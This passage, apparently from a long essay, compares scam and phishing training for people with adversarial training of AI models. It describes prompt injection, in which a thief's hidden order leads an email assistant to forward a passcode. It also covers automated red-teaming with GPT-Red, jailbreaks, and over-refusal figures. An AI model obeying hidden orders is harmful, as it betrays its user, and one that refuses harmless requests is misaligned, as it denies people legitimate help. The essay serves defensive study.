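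Practice is a better candidate, since both of the strongest randomised trials included a lot of it. But the Hutchinson pupils also did role-plays, so the difference may lie in how realistic the practice was. In the simulator, the person on the screen answered back, and the women learned what to do when a man ignored a refusal. A classmate playing a smoker is likely to give up after one "no, thanks" because he wants to finish the exercise.

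Timing could matter as much as realism. Police officers went back on patrol between sessions and tried out what they had learned within days, and the students took their course in the first year of university, when the risk is especially high. A third-grader with a paper-bag puppet might not be offered a cigarette for five years. The timing of the measurements also complicates any comparison between the courses, because most of the successes were measured within a year. The Hutchinson researchers reported no results until the end of school, about two years after the main lessons stopped. If they had looked in eighth grade, they might have found an effect that later faded.

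People also have different reasons for using what they were taught. The women in Senn and colleagues' trial had volunteered and strongly wanted to avoid assault. Pupils in a compulsory class may have wanted the cigarettes they were taught to refuse, and refusing could lose them a friend. Unlike those pupils, advisers, soldiers and police officers are still watched after the course by someone with power over their careers. An adviser can lose clients and a licence, and a Chicago officer has to file a report after using force. Untrained officers had the same incentives, so incentives alone can't explain why trained officers did better, but they may have made the training more effective.

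All of this evidence compares different courses for different people. No trial here gave one group the simulator and another the same material as a lecture, and none varied the incentives after the course. Until someone runs such trials, a bank designing a course for its call-centre staff has better reason to copy a whole programme that worked than to copy only the part that looks most important.

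## Fraud education and phishing training

The House Financial Services Committee (2026) cites an estimate that 15 million Americans were victims of online scams and attacks in 2025. Banks try to prevent fraud by teaching their customers about it. Bank of America, for example, planned to hold 1,000 seminars on the warning signs of scams in the second half of 2026, according to American Banker's *Bank of America's latest anti-fraud weapon*. But few researchers have tested whether such teaching works. In *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024), the Scams Against Older Adults Advisory Group of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reports that it found so little direct evidence that it also drew on research about health campaigns.

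### A mock scam on past victims

In 2014, Scheibe and colleagues published one of the few trials that tested people without their knowledge. They chose people who had already fallen for telemarketing scams. *Effective forewarning requires central route processing* (Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues, 2020) reports that they did not ask for these people's consent. Elderly volunteers from AARP, an American organisation for older people, phoned some of them to discuss fraud and warn them about a particular type of scam. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant who had worked as a telemarketer tried a mock scam by phone on these people and on others who had received no warning.

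The Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* describes a mock scam call in which an assistant told people that they qualified for a federal grant and that a company would charge $279 to help them apply. A real thief would have asked for a bank account number at once, but the assistant only asked them to accept a package with information and an invoice.

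People whom the volunteers had warned about either this scam or a different one were less likely to accept the package without hesitation. Those warned about the same scam more often refused outright, while those warned about a different one more often accepted with some scepticism. A sceptical person who accepts the package has more time to think before paying, but is still dealing with the thief.

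The warning about the same scam worked after two weeks but not after four, while the warning about a different scam still worked after four. The FTC's advisory group takes this as limited evidence that people remember the gist of a warning longer than its details. That explanation is incomplete, because people who heard about the same scam presumably heard the gist too. The pattern could also be due to chance, because dividing the participants by both warning and delay left fewer people in each comparison.

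A 2003 AARP study comes close to testing an if-then plan against phone fraud. People who made their own plan for ending a telemarketing call were later less responsive to a staged fraudulent sales call. Another message in AARP's research, which told people to imagine a man in a black ski mask at the door whenever they answered the phone, did not protect them. This is another reason for banks to give customers something to do instead of trying to frighten them.

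### A three-minute lesson and a reminder

*Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2021) tested a cheaper alternative to phone calls from volunteers. The researchers randomly assigned 1,976 American adults to watch a three-minute video about investment fraud, read the same information, or receive no lesson. The lesson covered five techniques: promises of huge returns, false expertise, claims that many similar people have already invested, artificial urgency, and gifts that create a sense of obligation.

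Participants then read two fraudulent investment offers and one genuine offer from a large brokerage firm. They rated from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to invest in each if they had the money. After three months, half of those who had received a lesson received it again in the other format. After six months, everyone rated a larger set of offers. The table shows the average ratings.

| | No lesson | Text | Video | Lesson and reminder |
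|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent offers, at once | 5.41 | 3.03 | 3.21 | – |
| Genuine offer, at once | 5.14 | 4.51 | 4.80 | – |
| Fraudulent offers, after six months | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Genuine offers, after six months | 4.8 | 4.5 to 4.8 | 4.5 to 4.8 | 4.6 |

At first, the lesson cut willingness to invest in the frauds by about 40 per cent and had a much smaller effect on the genuine offer. People slightly preferred the frauds without the lesson but clearly preferred the genuine investment after it. A general rise in suspicion would have lowered willingness to invest in both without reversing their order, so the lesson seems to have improved people's judgement.

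Six months later, a single lesson had no detectable effect. A lesson and a reminder still lowered willingness to invest in the frauds by 0.55 points, about a quarter of the original effect. The reminder was a full second lesson, so this result partly reflects having had a lesson three months earlier rather than six. People who received the reminder still rated the frauds above the genuine offers.

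The people who most needed protection also benefited least, since nearly all of the reminder's effect came from participants with higher cognitive ability and financial literacy. Six months later, among the third of participants with the lowest cognitive scores, those who had only read the text put the chance of losing money in the frauds about 6 percentage points lower than those who had received no lesson. Burke and colleagues suggest that people with more financial knowledge are more likely to invest and so to meet this kind of fraud, but this offers little reassurance to a bank whose customers are mostly targeted by phone.

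The trial measured intentions, since nobody had money at stake. It also had no persuasive salesman to answer people's doubts. Two of the researchers worked for the FINRA Investor Education Foundation, which funded the study and has an interest in education that works.

### Advice and practice

Burke and colleagues' lesson explained how fraudsters persuade people. Much public advice consists of simpler tips, such as looking for spelling mistakes, and these can make people suspicious of everything. Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023), in *Financial fraud in developing countries*, found that standard tips made people in Kenya overcautious without helping them tell scams from genuine messages. Their online survey (also described in Innovations for Poverty Action's *Can You Spot a Scam?*) showed 12 text messages to 1,000 people. The tips failed partly because official messages often contain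 the features that people are told to distrust. Banks could therefore help customers more by changing their own messages than by sending more tips.

Practice with feedback looks more promising. The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College's *People Can Spot a Scam After Seeing Fakes* describes an experiment by Clifford Robb and Stephen Wendel with more than 1,000 people. One group practised on an imitation email account that mixed genuine messages with fakes impersonating organisations such as the Social Security Administration. They could inspect the sender and links before deciding whether each message was real, then learned the answer and received tips for the next one. The exercise took less than five minutes and improved their ability to recognise scams days later. Reading advice, or the agency's existing warnings, did not help.

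*ShieldUp!*, the Indian game whose players temporarily became more sceptical of genuine offers, was also tested against ordinary advice in a trial with 3,000 people. Some played the game for about 15 minutes, others spent about 10 minutes on awareness videos and safety tips, and the rest played an unrelated game. *ShieldUp!* had a moderate effect on scam recognition, and the awareness material had a smaller one. The game's advantage remained after 21 days. However, the plan was to retest only the two trained groups, so the later results lack a proper untrained comparison.

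*Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (2026) tested older people in different roles in a simulated scam. Some experienced the scam, some helped a victim and some only watched. About a month later, 84 of them took a new test of whether they could spot the signs of fraud. With 17 people in the experiencer group and 19 in the control group, a difference between those two would have to reach about d = 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a useful effect of ordinary size.

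As in most such tests, people in Robb and Wendel's experiment and in *ShieldUp!* knew that some of the messages were fake.

### Knowing about the scam

Daiku and colleagues cite a Japanese police survey in which 70.7 per cent of scam victims already knew how the scam worked, but 67.4 per cent had not considered that they might be in one. The survey shows that many people can know about a scam and still miss it. It doesn't prove that the knowledge was useless, because it covers only victims. If 95 per cent of the people who resisted had known about the scam, knowledge might have protected many of them.

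To find out why, the researchers told some participants about an invented psychological phenomenon in which people become gullible when they read white letters on a black background, and said that con artists exploit this. The warning was one item in a questionnaire presented as unrelated to the experiment. Participants then saw an advertisement for bottled water in white letters on black. Some read it carefully, while others had to do sums at the same time.

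Careful readers who had received the warning rated the advertisement as more manipulative than those who had not, at 5.01 out of 7 compared with 4.20. Among people doing sums, the ratings were 4.47 with the warning and 4.35 without it, a difference that could be chance. Nearly all of the warned participants recognised the warning when asked afterwards, so they had learned it but may not have thought of it when it mattered. The thief in the bank call keeps the woman busy in much the same way, though the fear of losing her savings is a stronger distraction than sums.

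A staged technical support scam showed a similar failure. Bullée and colleagues (2016) gave people a leaflet about such scams, and these people also received an identity card holder with a further warning on it. Two weeks after getting the leaflet, they were no better at resisting a scam than people who had not received it, according to the FTC's advisory group. More than half complied when a caller asked them to enter a number from the back of the card.

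An alert at the moment of payment doesn't rely on people remembering earlier training, though it comes too late to count as resistance training. NAB's *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* (2025) reports that, over two months, customers of the Australian bank abandoned payments worth A$48.5 million after seeing alerts. The figure doesn't show how many of the payments were fraudulent, how many customers would have changed their minds anyway, or how many later paid by another route. *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App*, a registered experiment, provides the comparison missing from NAB's figures by randomly assigning people making a simulated payment to receive fraud tips, a visual warning or neither.

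Scammers also prepare their victims for these alerts. In interviews published in 2023, people who had paid scammers with gift cards said they had been coached to ignore the warning signs they saw in the shops. Banas and Miller studied this kind of attack on an inoculation in the laboratory.

Warnings can also protect banks from liability, even when customers ignore them. In a New Zealand case, somebody moved $16,700 out of a couple's joint accounts the day after a password reset. The bank had texted a warning to one of them and was not liable for the loss, according to the ombudsman's case note, *Clear scam warnings meant bank not liable for fraud loss* (2026). Because banks have this reason to send warnings, the number they send is poor evidence of how well they prevent fraud.

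### Lessons for employees who click

Employers have the same problem, often with more money at stake. The House Financial Services Committee cites a school district in Arkansas that sent $3.2 million to thieves posing as a contractor. Most large employers require an annual course on computer security, and many also send staff simulated phishing emails. In embedded training, an employee who clicks on the link in such an email immediately sees a page explaining the mistake. The idea is that people learn best just after discovering that they were fooled, which fits Sagarin and colleagues' finding that showing people their vulnerability works better than telling them about it. Developers similarly train language models on successful attacks, although employees, unlike models, can skip the lesson by closing the page.

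Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested both kinds of training at UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre. Over eight months in 2023, its 19,789 full-time employees received one simulated phishing email a month. The emails used ten lures, including a fake password problem and a supposed change in holiday policy. Employees knew that the organisation ran such exercises but not when.

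The medical centre randomly divided employees into five groups. Members of the control group saw an ordinary error page if they clicked. The others saw one of four lessons:

- a static page of general advice
- an interactive exercise with general questions and answers
- a static page pointing out the warning signs in the email they had just received
- an interactive exercise about that email

The researchers first tested whether the annual course helped. Each employee's deadline depended on when they had joined, so in any month some had just taken the course and others had taken it almost a year earlier. Recent trainees were no less likely to click. Each additional 30 days since the course multiplied the odds of clicking by 0.998, a negligible decrease, whereas the odds would have risen if the course had a benefit that faded over time.

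This comparison can detect only a benefit that fades. If the course had permanently improved everyone's judgement, recent and earlier trainees would also have clicked equally often. The study can't completely rule out a permanent benefit, because it had no group that never took the course. But such a benefit is unlikely, since in earlier studies people's scores on security tests fell back to their starting level within months.

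Embedded training had a small effect. After adjusting for the lure and other differences, Ho and colleagues found that the odds of clicking were 9.5 per cent lower in the training groups. The table shows the share of each group that clicked, with a simple average for the four kinds of training.

| Lure | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
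| Benefits enrolment | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Shared document | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| Medical file on OneDrive | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Holiday policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

The average difference is 1.7 percentage points, far smaller than the differences between lures, so an employer can easily mistake the effect of a weaker lure for learning. A company that sent the holiday email in January and the password email in August would see clicks fall from about 31 per cent to 2 per cent even if nobody had learned anything. Some earlier studies that reported success tracked clicks over time without a control group, so weaker lures could explain part of the improvement.

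The 1.7 points are the effect of running the programme rather than of taking a lesson, because only employees who clicked saw any training, and fewer than 10 per cent clicked in the first month. By the end, 56 per cent had clicked at least once, including hundreds who avoided the first seven lures and fell for the eighth. Avoiding one lure was therefore a poor sign that an employee needed no training.

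### The employees who finished the lesson

When employees did see a lesson, more than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and between 37 and 51 per cent, depending on the type of lesson, lasted no measurable time. Script-blocking software could account for some of these zeros. Employees finished only 24 per cent of sessions. They were no less likely to finish a repeat session than a first one, so boredom with repeated lessons doesn't explain the low completion rate.

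The most encouraging result is that, in the interactive groups, employees who completed a lesson had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking on a later lure than those who did not. However, the researchers randomly assigned only the type of lesson, and employees chose whether to finish it. Most closed the page immediately. Those who finished were probably more careful, more obedient or more interested in security, so they might have clicked less often even without the lesson.

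Ho and colleagues argue against this explanation. If finishing a lesson merely identified careful people, those who finished a static lesson should also have clicked less afterwards, and they did not. This is reasonable but not decisive, because interactive lessons were harder to finish, so the employees who finished them may have been more careful than those who finished static ones. Finishing a static page only meant reaching the bottom and pressing a button, while finishing an interactive lesson meant answering every question. Fewer people finished the interactive lessons, especially the general version, which employees completed in 15.6 per cent of sessions, compared with 32.6 per cent for the general static page.

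Each additional static lesson that employees completed was associated with 18.5 per cent higher odds of clicking again, but selection could also explain this. Only people who keep clicking get the chance to complete several lessons, so those who completed more may have been easier to fool to begin with. The researchers adjusted for the number of earlier failures, but people with the same number can still differ in how likely they are to click. The interactive groups did not show the same pattern, which gives some reason to suspect the static lesson itself.

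### Twenty chances to click

Suppose the 19 per cent really is an effect of the lesson, and an employer gets everyone to finish it. A lure that used to fool 10 per cent of staff would then fool about 8 per cent. If a thief sends it to 20 people, and each decides independently, the chance that at least one clicks is:

before training: 1 − 0.90²⁰ = 0.88

after training: 1 − 0.92²⁰ = 0.81

If a thief writes to 20 people and training cuts each person's chance of clicking from 10 to 8 per cent, the thief's chance of getting at least one click falls only from 88 to 81 per cent. To bring it below half, training would have to cut the individual click rate to about 3.4 per cent, and the thief could make up for even that by writing to more people.

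Employees do not decide independently. If one recognises the email and warns the others, the chance of a click is lower than the formula gives. An employee who clicks may still notice something wrong before typing a password. But if one stolen password is enough to enter the company's network, training that leaves several people likely to click gives little protection.

A small drop in the share of people who fall for a fraud barely helps a company defending one network, but it could save a bank's customers a lot of money. If 20 customers receive the same fraudulent call and the share who comply falls from 10 to 8 per cent, the expected number of victims falls from 2 to 1.6. The thief will probably still find a victim, but each customer has her own savings to lose, so preventing one theft in five is worthwhile.

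### Training that may have done harm

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) reports a more discouraging result than the small benefit Ho and colleagues found. The study followed 14,773 employees of a large company, from field workers to accountants, for 15 months. Some employees were sent to a page of advice, which they could ignore, if they clicked on a simulated phishing email or did something else dangerous, such as entering a password. Those with access to this training became more likely to fall for later emails than those without it.

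One possible reason is that the training gives employees a false sense of security. Those who see a friendly training page after a mistake may conclude that the IT department is watching over them and that a click has no serious consequences. Lain and colleagues mention this explanation, but it remains a guess. The result also comes from one company and one kind of static, voluntary page. Ho and colleagues found that embedded training helped slightly overall, so it does not always do harm.

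Two other measures in the same company worked better. Short warnings above suspicious emails reduced dangerous clicks, and adding a list of reasons made no significant difference. The company also gave employees a button for reporting suspicious messages. They reported new phishing campaigns within minutes and kept using the button throughout the study. If a thief emails 20 employees, a report from one of them can lead the company to block the email for everyone. Reporting helps most against mass emails, and much less against a message sent to one person.

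Ho and colleagues summarise a smaller 2024 study in which Lain's team found that embedded training slightly reduced clicks. Employees who received only a deterrent email, which warned of consequences if they failed future tests, did just as well. Being reminded that phishing exists may therefore matter more than what the lesson teaches.

The bare warning in Maertens and colleagues' experiments had a much smaller effect, perhaps because it carried no threat of consequences for the viewer. But an employee who fears punishment might also hide a mistake that the company needs to hear about quickly.

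### Whether poor delivery is to blame

Several large studies have reached more favourable conclusions. Hossein Siadati and colleagues analysed eight months of embedded training at a company with 19,000 employees and concluded that it made people better at spotting persuasive lures. In a sample of 7,089 organisations in Korea, Eunkyung Kweon and colleagues found fewer security incidents among those that spent more time on training. Both studies cover real workplaces, but neither randomly assigned the training. An organisation that invests in training probably also buys better email filters and updates its software, either of which could prevent incidents.

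Many laboratory trials with comparison groups found that training improved people's ability to identify phishing. Their participants had volunteered and often spent several minutes on the material (15 in one study), whereas the typical hospital employee closed the page within seconds. Defenders of training can reasonably argue that the hospital study tested a lesson that hardly anyone took. Robb and Wendel's experiment supports this argument, since five minutes of practice still helped days later.

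But more time on the existing lessons may not be enough. At UC San Diego Health, employees who had spent more total time on training were no less likely to click, and the compulsory annual course had no visible benefit either. In 2024, Lain's team found that neither requiring embedded training nor rewarding people for it made it more effective. Better training would probably have to change the lesson as well as the incentives, for example by giving everyone realistic practice instead of showing a page only to those who click. The Chicago police course and the sexual assault resistance course both gave everyone such practice, with many hours of instruction. Ho and colleagues accept that live, individual teaching might do much better than web pages, but doubt that employers could afford it at scale.

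They think most organisations would get better value from technical protection. A password manager fills in a password only on the website it belongs to, however convincing the email was. With a physical security key, which the user plugs in or taps to log in, the woman in the bank call would have no code to read out. Neither tool would stop her from logging in and moving her savings to a "safe account", so she would still need to recognise that request or refuse it by habit.

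## Adversarial training of AI models

In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that make a language model respond incorrectly, then train it to respond correctly to them. Because they change its weights directly, the model can't skip the training the way an employee can close a phishing lesson.

### The objective and the loop

The method grew out of research on image recognition, where changes too small for a person to notice can make a model misread a picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a formula equivalent to this one:

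min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The table explains the symbols, first for a picture and then for the woman's AI assistant. The assistant summarises her email and may come across an order that a thief has hidden in a message.

| Symbol | For a picture | For the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| x | The original picture | Her request and her inbox |
| y | The correct label | A correct summary |
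| δ | A change to the pixels | The thief's hidden order |
| S | All the changes the attacker may make | Anything the thief can write in his own email |
| θ | The model's weights | The model's weights |
| f_θ(x + δ) | The label the model gives the altered picture | What the assistant does with the altered inbox |
| L | The loss, which is larger the worse the label | The loss, which is larger the worse the response |
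| E | The average over many pictures | The average over many requests and inboxes |

Suppose the thief can choose between three hidden orders, and the assistant still gives the right summary with a probability of 90, 74 or 14 per cent, depending on the order. A common measure of loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which gives about 0.1, 0.3 and 2.0. The inner part of the formula, "max over δ", picks the worst case, 2.0. The outer part, "min over θ", means choosing the weights that minimise the average of these worst cases. Ordinary training would instead minimise the average loss on inboxes as they usually arrive, most of which contain no hidden order.

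Developers can't solve the formula in one step, so they alternate between its two parts. First they search for an order that makes the assistant forward a passcode. Then they pair the email containing that order with the right response, a summary of the inbox, and adjust the weights to make that response more likely. The adjusted model has different weaknesses, so they search again.

### Lessons from image recognition

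Mądry's team tested the method on handwritten digits. A network with ordinary training classified 99.2 per cent of them correctly, but only 6.4 per cent after a one-step attack altered the pixels. The team then trained a network on digits altered by a stronger attack, which refined its changes over many steps. This network classified 98.8 per cent of unaltered digits correctly, and 89.3 per cent under the strongest attack in the tests.

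Adversarial training worked less well on colour photographs. It lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent, and the strongest attack still cut accuracy to 45.8 per cent.

The method also failed in some experiments. When the attacker could make large changes, training on the one-step attack gave no protection against the many-step attack, because the network had learned only the narrow set of changes that the one-step attack produced. On images of digits, protection fell sharply when the changes were somewhat larger than those used in training. Very small networks trained on the many-step attack ended up giving every picture the same label, much as a language model can fail by refusing everything.

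### Attacks made of text

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) gives two reasons why adversarial training is harder with language models. One is that the possible inputs are so numerous and varied. The other is that words can't be changed by tiny amounts, as a pixel's brightness can, so a search for attacks can't proceed in small steps. Developers instead collect attacks from people or have another model write them.

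They can also alter the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, instead of the text itself. Activations can change gradually, as pixels can, which makes the search for a damaging change much faster. But the most damaging change may not correspond to any text an attacker could write.

The other difficulty is that a model writes its answer one token at a time, so training may only teach it to begin with a stock refusal. That looks safe in an ordinary test, but the test doesn't show whether the model would correct itself after starting a harmful answer.

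With a jailbreak, the right response is usually a refusal. With prompt injection it is harder to define, because an assistant that refuses to read the inbox has also failed its user. *PIPETTE* (2026) lists four ways to teach a model to ignore the hidden order and finish the task:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies the correct response and makes it more likely.
- In preference optimisation, the developer supplies a correct response and a hijacked one, and makes the model favour the first.
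- In distillation, the model learns to imitate a teacher model that has seen the same material without the attack.
- In reinforcement learning, the model earns a reward for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

### Recent results

The largest published example uses GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI built to attack its other models. OpenAI trained it at the same time as a varied group of defending models (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). GPT-Red was rewarded when an attack succeeded, and a defender was rewarded for resisting the attack and completing its original task. The researchers used many defenders because GPT-Red had tended to settle on a narrow range of attacks when it trained against only one.

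In a test against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human testers, according to a companion article, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One version, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which are user messages meant to override the developer's instructions.

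Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 on attacks unlike those in its training. They ranked attacks by how often they had worked, trained the model on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back whole sets of tasks, including all software tasks. On these tests the model's success rate rose above 50 per cent and reached 89 per cent on some. In a separate exercise, where GPT-Red could try attacks and revise them, fewer than 4 per cent of the attacks succeeded.

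GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a collection from a 2025 competition, apart from one apparent failure that was a grading error. This is weaker evidence, because the competitors wrote those attacks for earlier models and could not revise them. Defences that are strong against a fixed set of attacks often fail against attackers who adapt. The GPT-Red exercise is a better test in that respect, but GPT-Red also supplied the attacks used in training, so an attacker with a different style might do better.

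Attack success rates are hard to compare between companies for a similar reason. An attacker that has practised on one family of models may miss the weaknesses of another. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) urges caution about its own Gray Swan results because the automated attacker had trained against Claude models. *AdvSim2Real* (2026), a paper on training agents to browse the web safely, notes that its training and test attackers see different information and may not be equally strong.

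A public competition avoids some of these problems by letting people attack many models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes one in which 464 people made about 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent. The rate depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability, which suggests that developers can't rely on greater ability alone to make models resistant. Even the lowest rate leaves a risk, because an attacker can try many times.

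### Resistance and over-refusal side by side

These attack success rates mean little without figures for harmless requests. *TRACER* (Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas, 2026) reports both for a small open-weight model that solved maths problems while reading untrusted material. For commercial models, the main sources are system cards, in which developers describe the tests they ran before release. Anthropic published one for Claude Sonnet 5 and later another that covers Claude Mythos 5.1.

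| Model | Harmful requests and attacks | Harmless requests and tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained by Mishra and colleagues | Success of attacks in retrieved documents fell from 65.5% to 6.1% | 78–82% of answers correct without an attack |
| GPT-5.6 | Under 4% of attacks succeeded in the held-out exercise | No increase in over-refusal in OpenAI's tests |
| Claude Sonnet 5, cybersecurity tests | Refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 | Refused more harmless requests than Sonnet 4.6 |
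| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Gave bad answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models | Rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects |

Claude Sonnet 5 became stricter and made more mistakes with honest users, while Claude Mythos 5.1 moved the other way and was lenient with honest users and with some harmful requests. A shift in response bias (c) could explain both patterns, though the models may also differ in discrimination (d′). Both models also received many other kinds of training, so adversarial training may not explain either result.

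GPT-5.6 is better evidence that adversarial training can improve a model's ability to tell attacks from legitimate requests, because it became more resistant without refusing more harmless requests. OpenAI makes the same point, noting that a model that does less is naturally harder to attack. The training reward may explain GPT-5.6's result, since a defender that refused the whole task earned nothing for completing it. Such a reward suits prompt injection because each test includes a legitimate task to finish, which a plain harmful request lacks.

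OpenAI has since reported progress on jailbreaks, which made up a smaller part of GPT-Red's training. According to its account of the development of GPT-6 Astra, the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its safety overview, OpenAI credits new training methods and says the improvement extends to longer exchanges. The 91.5 per cent figure doesn't measure how often the model refuses legitimate requests, so some of the gain could come from refusing more often in general.

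Filters around a model can hide the effects of its training. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's safeguards affected independent tests of Claude Fable 5. When one tester ran a set of tasks, the safeguards sent about 8 per cent of them to an older model. Another tester had nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions refused.

### Adversarial training and inoculation

Like inoculation, adversarial training exposes its target to attacks in advance, but McGuire chose counterarguments weak enough for people to defeat, whereas developers look for attacks that succeed. The digit experiments show why, since training on a weak attack gave no protection against a strong one. GPT-5.6 did learn from the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks, but "weaker" here means only that they worked less often, not that anyone had made them easy to resist.

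The other difference is that McGuire's students read a refutation, while a model may receive only the correct output. For example, the woman's assistant can be trained on a correct summary of an inbox that contains the thief's order, without an explanation of why it should ignore the order.

The processes are even less alike. McGuire thought people needed a motive and time to collect arguments, but a model in adversarial training needs neither, because an algorithm changes its weights. Still, the model can learn more than a stock refusal. In several examples that Wallace and colleagues print, GPT-5.6 identifies an instruction as malicious or untrusted in its written reasoning, then returns to the task. This is more like recognising a manipulation technique, which prebunking teaches people to do, than refuting an argument. Deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about written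 rules, comes closer to supplying reasons.

People and models fail in partly similar ways. In the pooled studies, inoculated people resisted new arguments about as well as those the inoculation had refuted. GPT-5.6 also resisted many attacks it had not seen, but a change of setting that would seem trivial to a person can greatly affect a model's resistance. Mishra and colleagues found that the same attack succeeded 18 per cent of the time in a follow-up message and 53 per cent in retrieved material. They conclude that developers have to train and test models on every route an attack can take.

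A model's protection lasts until developers change its weights, which they do often and for reasons that may have nothing to do with safety. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety training even when nobody intended it to. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) cites work by Korbak and colleagues in which the effects of training on alignment often did not survive later training. Developers can repeat the adversarial training, much as psychologists give people boosters, but a model loses its protection because new training interferes with the old, not because time passes.

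Over-refusal is the closest match, since it is the same kind of error as suspicion of honest callers. But adversarial training does not match McGuire's design for inoculation in input or process, so it is not a counterpart.

### Phishing simulation as a closer match

Phishing simulation is a closer analogy for adversarial training, because it uses full-strength lures and teaches employees after they make a mistake. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar routine for a browser agent, in which an automated attacker keeps looking for weaknesses so that the company can fix them before criminals find them.

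In the trial at UC San Diego Health, staff who had avoided several phishing lures could still fall for the next one. Similarly, a model may resist an attack in one context and follow it in another.

An employee has to read the advice, remember it and apply it to another email weeks later, whereas a model's developers adjust its weights after each batch of mistakes and can do so thousands of times. This may help explain why the hospital's training lowered clicks by only 1.7 percentage points, while Mishra and colleagues cut the success of one kind of attack by 59 points. The employer's lures also stayed the same however well employees did, but GPT-Red's attacks changed as the defenders improved.

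The practice exercise by Robb and Wendel is an even closer human method. People sorted genuine messages from fakes and learned the answer after each one, even when they had wrongly rejected a genuine message. A defender in GPT-Red's training likewise has to complete honest work as well as resist attacks. An employer who wanted to copy the useful part of adversarial training could therefore give all employees such exercises and replace the lures they had learned to spot. The two methods are still alike mainly in their input and feedback, because nobody can adjust an employee's memory directly.

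### Resisting bad persuasion and accepting good correction

A model that never changes its answer resists every manipulator but also ignores every valid correction. The woman's assistant should accept her correction if it has misread the date of a payment, but it should not accept a false date just because a stranger's email insists on it.

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), Elias Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained models to resist persuasion toward wrong answers and accept persuasion toward right ones. Their tests contained equal numbers of both kinds of persuasion. Models trained only to resist became better at keeping right answers but largely lost the ability to accept corrections. Models trained only to accept had the opposite problem. Training models to do both gave the best overall accuracy.

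The benefit extended to teams of models. When a strong model discussed a question with a weaker one, the team's accuracy depended on which spoke first. Balanced training made the team perform well in either order, while one-sided training did not remove this dependence and made teams perform worse.

Unlike the classical inoculation experiments, this test gives credit for changing an answer when the new one is right. But it is easiest to run on questions with known answers. Political and moral disputes have no answer key to show whether a change of mind was an improvement.

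*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as the same fault, in which the way a request is presented changes an answer that should stay the same. The researchers use the model's answer to a plain request to train it to answer disguised or flattering versions. With jailbreaks, the model already refuses the plain request and learns to refuse the disguised one too.

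Consistency training makes sense when only the presentation of a prompt has changed. It would be harmful if the user had added a good argument or a new fact, because the model would learn to ignore that too. Someone therefore has to separate pressure from evidence before the training starts, whereas balanced training includes cases of both.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting shares McGuire's term but addresses a different problem. Training data often teaches a useful skill together with an unwanted trait. The developer trains the model on examples that include an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then removes the instruction when the model goes into use. The model is then less likely to show the trait.

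In the simplest experiment in *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered other questions in Spanish and in capitals too. When the researchers began the training examples with "You always speak in Spanish" and removed that sentence after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

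Tan and colleagues argue that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising to the model. If a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1 per cent, its loss is −ln(0.01), or 4.6, and training has to change the weights a lot to reduce it. If the instruction raises the probability to 90 per cent, the loss is only 0.1 and the weights need little change. Nothing in the prompt makes the capitals more likely, so the model learns to use them generally.

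Several results support this. Irrelevant instructions did not work. When the researchers first taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, the instruction "You are Bob" worked about as well as asking for Spanish directly, though the effect was weaker in a similar test with capital letters. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the instructions that best produced a trait before training generally suppressed it most afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of their five cases.

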